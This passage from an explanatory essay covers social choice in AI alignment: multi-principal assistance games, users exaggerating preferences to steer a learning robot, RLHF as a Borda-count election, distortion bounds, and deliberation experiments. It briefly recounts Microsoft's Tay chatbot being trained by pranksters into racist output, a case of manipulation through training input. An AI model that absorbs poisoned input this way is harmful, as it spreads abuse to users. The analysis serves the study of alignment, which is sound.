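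People probably would not accept this. Both papers raise the possibility that they might agree at the start and rebel later. In the simulation, the losing principal's own forecast of future reward dropped sharply once the agent turned away, which is when a real partner would be tempted to leave. The simulation had no human principals, so it can't show how many people would leave.

A deeper objection is that Alice and Bob both like the cake plan only because at least one of them is badly wrong. To an observer who thinks red and green equally likely, the plan is worth 15 points to each, less than the 20 they would get by sharing. The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. The case for the method is strongest when the principals have compared their evidence and still disagree, as Critch and Russell assume, and weakest when one principal had less access to information.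 A patient with mistaken ideas about medicine should perhaps have less influence over a hospital robot's diagnosis, but that doesn't mean her comfort should count for less. A designer could set a minimum weight for each principal, though this would make the plan less efficient as the principals judge it at the start.

### Teaching a machine by exaggerating

In an assistance game with one person, the person has every reason to teach the robot accurately. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that learns from several people and tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. Each person then has a reason to exaggerate their preferences to pull the robot towards what they want.

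Suppose the robot learns the residents' preferred temperature by watching them set the thermostat and taking the average. Dana wants 18 degrees, Emil 20 and Farah 22, so honest settings produce 20. Farah can get her 22 by setting the thermostat to 28. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common family of learning methods can be manipulated in the same way, because these methods match the average of the demonstrations. They also give a fast algorithm for finding the best exaggeration, so the difficulty of the calculation would not protect the robot.

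Their example of the danger is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

The designer could set the thermostat to the middle setting instead of the average. Farah then gains nothing by going above 22, since the middle setting stays at 20. In most tasks, the options don't lie on a single line as temperatures do. For these tasks, Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's 1978 theorem, which extends the earlier result to rules that use chance. According to the theorem, every rule that gives people no reason to mislead is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person choose from a menu.

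Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person. If Farah has to sit in a room at 28 degrees while the robot watches, lying makes her uncomfortable. Let *β* be the weight she puts on the direct results of her demonstration relative to the robot's later behaviour. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*. In a single-step task, she loses at least *β* by giving a dishonest demonstration and gains at most *M*, so she has no reason to lie when *β* is greater than *M*.

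Smaller losses of reward also discourage manipulation. In a vote among three people on three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from one third to one ninth when *β* rises from 0 to 1. But the full guarantee requires people to get a large part of their reward from their own work, so the protection weakens as the machine does more for them and its decisions matter more.

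### The voting rule inside a language model

Companies have already built machines that combine the preferences of many people, often without describing them that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. The developers fit a reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The method treats disagreement between people as noise around one correct opinion.

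When people really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on which voting rule that election follows. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count would, by each answer's chance of beating another answer picked at random.

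If the 23 voters were comparing three answers, RLHF would therefore favour C, although 13 of them prefer B to C. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a public assistant, but critics complain that it rewards blandness. Some developers first record only the majority's view of each pair, so the rule instead counts how many pairwise contests each answer wins. A, B and C would then tie with one win each.

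Adding a paraphrase of an existing answer can also change the result. Suppose somebody adds a paraphrase of B, and the voters are evenly split between the two versions. Each version of B now wins 35.5 comparisons, C wins 35 and A wins 32, so B overtakes C although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but the designer then has to decide when two answers count as similar.

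A more surprising failure arises because a practical reward model can't score every answer separately. It has to generalise to answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for a simple class of such models, the scores can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. This breaks Arrow's third condition, which nearly every ordinary voting rule satisfies. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

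RLHF does respect majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, according to work by Xiao and colleagues cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). Designers can also change the rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) replace the usual training objective with others that approximate different voting rules, so the developer has to choose one openly.

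### What comparisons leave out

Even a good voting rule can't recover information missing from the comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could have given its users to the average utility it does give them.

They assume that people choose with some randomness. If a user's utilities for two answers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by *d*, the user picks the better answer with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)). Here *β* measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer, and is unrelated to Fickinger's *β*.

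Suppose 60 per cent of users get a utility of 0.1 from answer X and nothing from Y, while the other 40 per cent get 0.9 from Y and nothing from X. The average utility is 0.06 for X and 0.36 for Y. When *β* is 5, X wins only 38 per cent of the comparisons, because users who slightly prefer X often pick Y by mistake. When *β* is 20, X wins 53 per cent, and a method that selects the winner of most comparisons chooses X, although its average utility is a sixth of Y's. More reliable choices make the result worse here because the comparisons reflect how strongly users feel only through their mistakes.

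Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly *β*/2, or 10 when *β* is 20. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. For large *β*, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

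Nash learning looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the model compete to give the answer that people prefer. Despite its name, it doesn't maximise the Nash product. When majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a lottery over the answers. For the 23 voters, it gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, which RLHF scores highest, with only 1/11.

These are worst-case results about idealised users, so they don't show that today's models deliver a tenth of what they could. But they give designers a reason to collect more than one comparison from each person and record who made each one. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one, since each answer wins half the time in both. A developer with only this data can't maximise the product or the minimum of users' utilities.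 Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of users and maximise any welfare function.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Zhong and colleagues, describes a method that learns separate preferences for several parties and then combines them with a welfare function, such as the sum, the product, or the minimum with ties broken by the next-worst-off party.

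*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also starts from individual preferences. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's measurable features. A list of numbers, called the model's impact, then captures everything about the model that affects people's welfare, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. Finding the model with the largest total welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem. A designer can add limits, such as a cap on how much harm the model may do to any person or group.

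The same framework yields rules that give people no reason to lie. Under one, people vote separately on each decision the model will face, and only the side they choose counts. Exaggerating therefore doesn't help them, but the vote also ignores how strongly they really feel. Another rule is the random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce its average effects, so a company wouldn't need to switch between models.

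### Letting people vote on the rule

Most of this work is theoretical, but in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to choose a rule. Groups of four played an online investment game for money. Each player received some coins, with one player often getting more than the rest, and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew, and a rule divided it among the players. After trying two rules, the players voted for the one they wanted to use again.

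The researchers trained simulated players to behave and vote like the human ones, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win votes. They compared it with rules designed by people. One divided the pot equally, another paid players in proportion to the number of coins they put in, and a third paid them in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in. New human players preferred the machine's rule to all of these. It took account of how much each player could give, and it returned very little to those who gave only a small part of what they had.

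This is good evidence that a machine can find a rule people like, but a popular rule may still be unfair to a minority. Three players who start with less can outvote the one who starts with more, and the training rewarded the machine for winning the vote. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained a machine for a related game about a shared resource, this time to maximise the players' total return instead of votes. It learned to be generous when resources were plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who kept everything. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the machine's and that people could understand, and players preferred the simpler rule to the machine's. Designers may therefore have to simplify a rule to get people to accept it.

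### A machine that drafts what a group thinks

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used a voting rule to choose statements that might represent a whole group. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and each participant wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised one.

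More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The researchers also tried the system in an online citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

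The first vote in this process is a simulation, so a participant whose views the model predicts badly has less influence over the draft. Asking for criticism gives that person a chance to correct the draft, which the absent collaborator in the protected-file example didn't have. Because the process produces a single statement, a well-written compromise can also conceal that the group has no common ground on some questions. Halpern and colleagues list such mediators among several ways AI could support collective decisions. Another is generative social choice, which can use a language model to write a set of statements that represents the different views in a population, instead of a single consensus statement.

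### Who counts, and which preferences

All these rules take a list of people as given. The schedule worth (9, 9, 1) had a higher sum than the one worth (5, 5, 5), 19 to 15. Suppose a neighbour across the yard gets nothing from the first schedule and 5 from the second. If she is included, the totals become 19 and 20, and the second schedule is chosen instead. Axioms about adding or multiplying utilities cannot determine whether she belongs on the list.

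In RLHF, the evaluators have usually been whoever the company hired. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects their preferences, not society's. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could select evaluators the way organisers select citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives. They add that small children and animals may need others to speak for them. Better sampling can make the evaluators resemble a chosen population, but someone still has to choose that population. For example, the users of a hiring system are employers, while the people it affects most are applicants.

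The designer also has to decide which of a person's preferences to use. Farah may click on whatever is in front of her and later wish she had chosen something else. She may ask for little because she has never had much, so her low demands would be poor evidence of what she needs. Conitzer and colleagues ask how the judgements people express in training relate to their actual preferences. A comparison of two answers, made in a few seconds for pay, may be only loosely related to what someone would want after thinking about it.

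Some preferences are about other people. Suppose 5 of Dana's 9 points under the first schedule come from the pleasure of seeing Farah do badly. Harsanyi thought that a social utility function should exclude such antisocial preferences. If the robot leaves them out, the first schedule is worth 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, less than the second, which is still worth 15. But the designer then has to judge which of Dana's wishes are malicious, and Dana may not agree.
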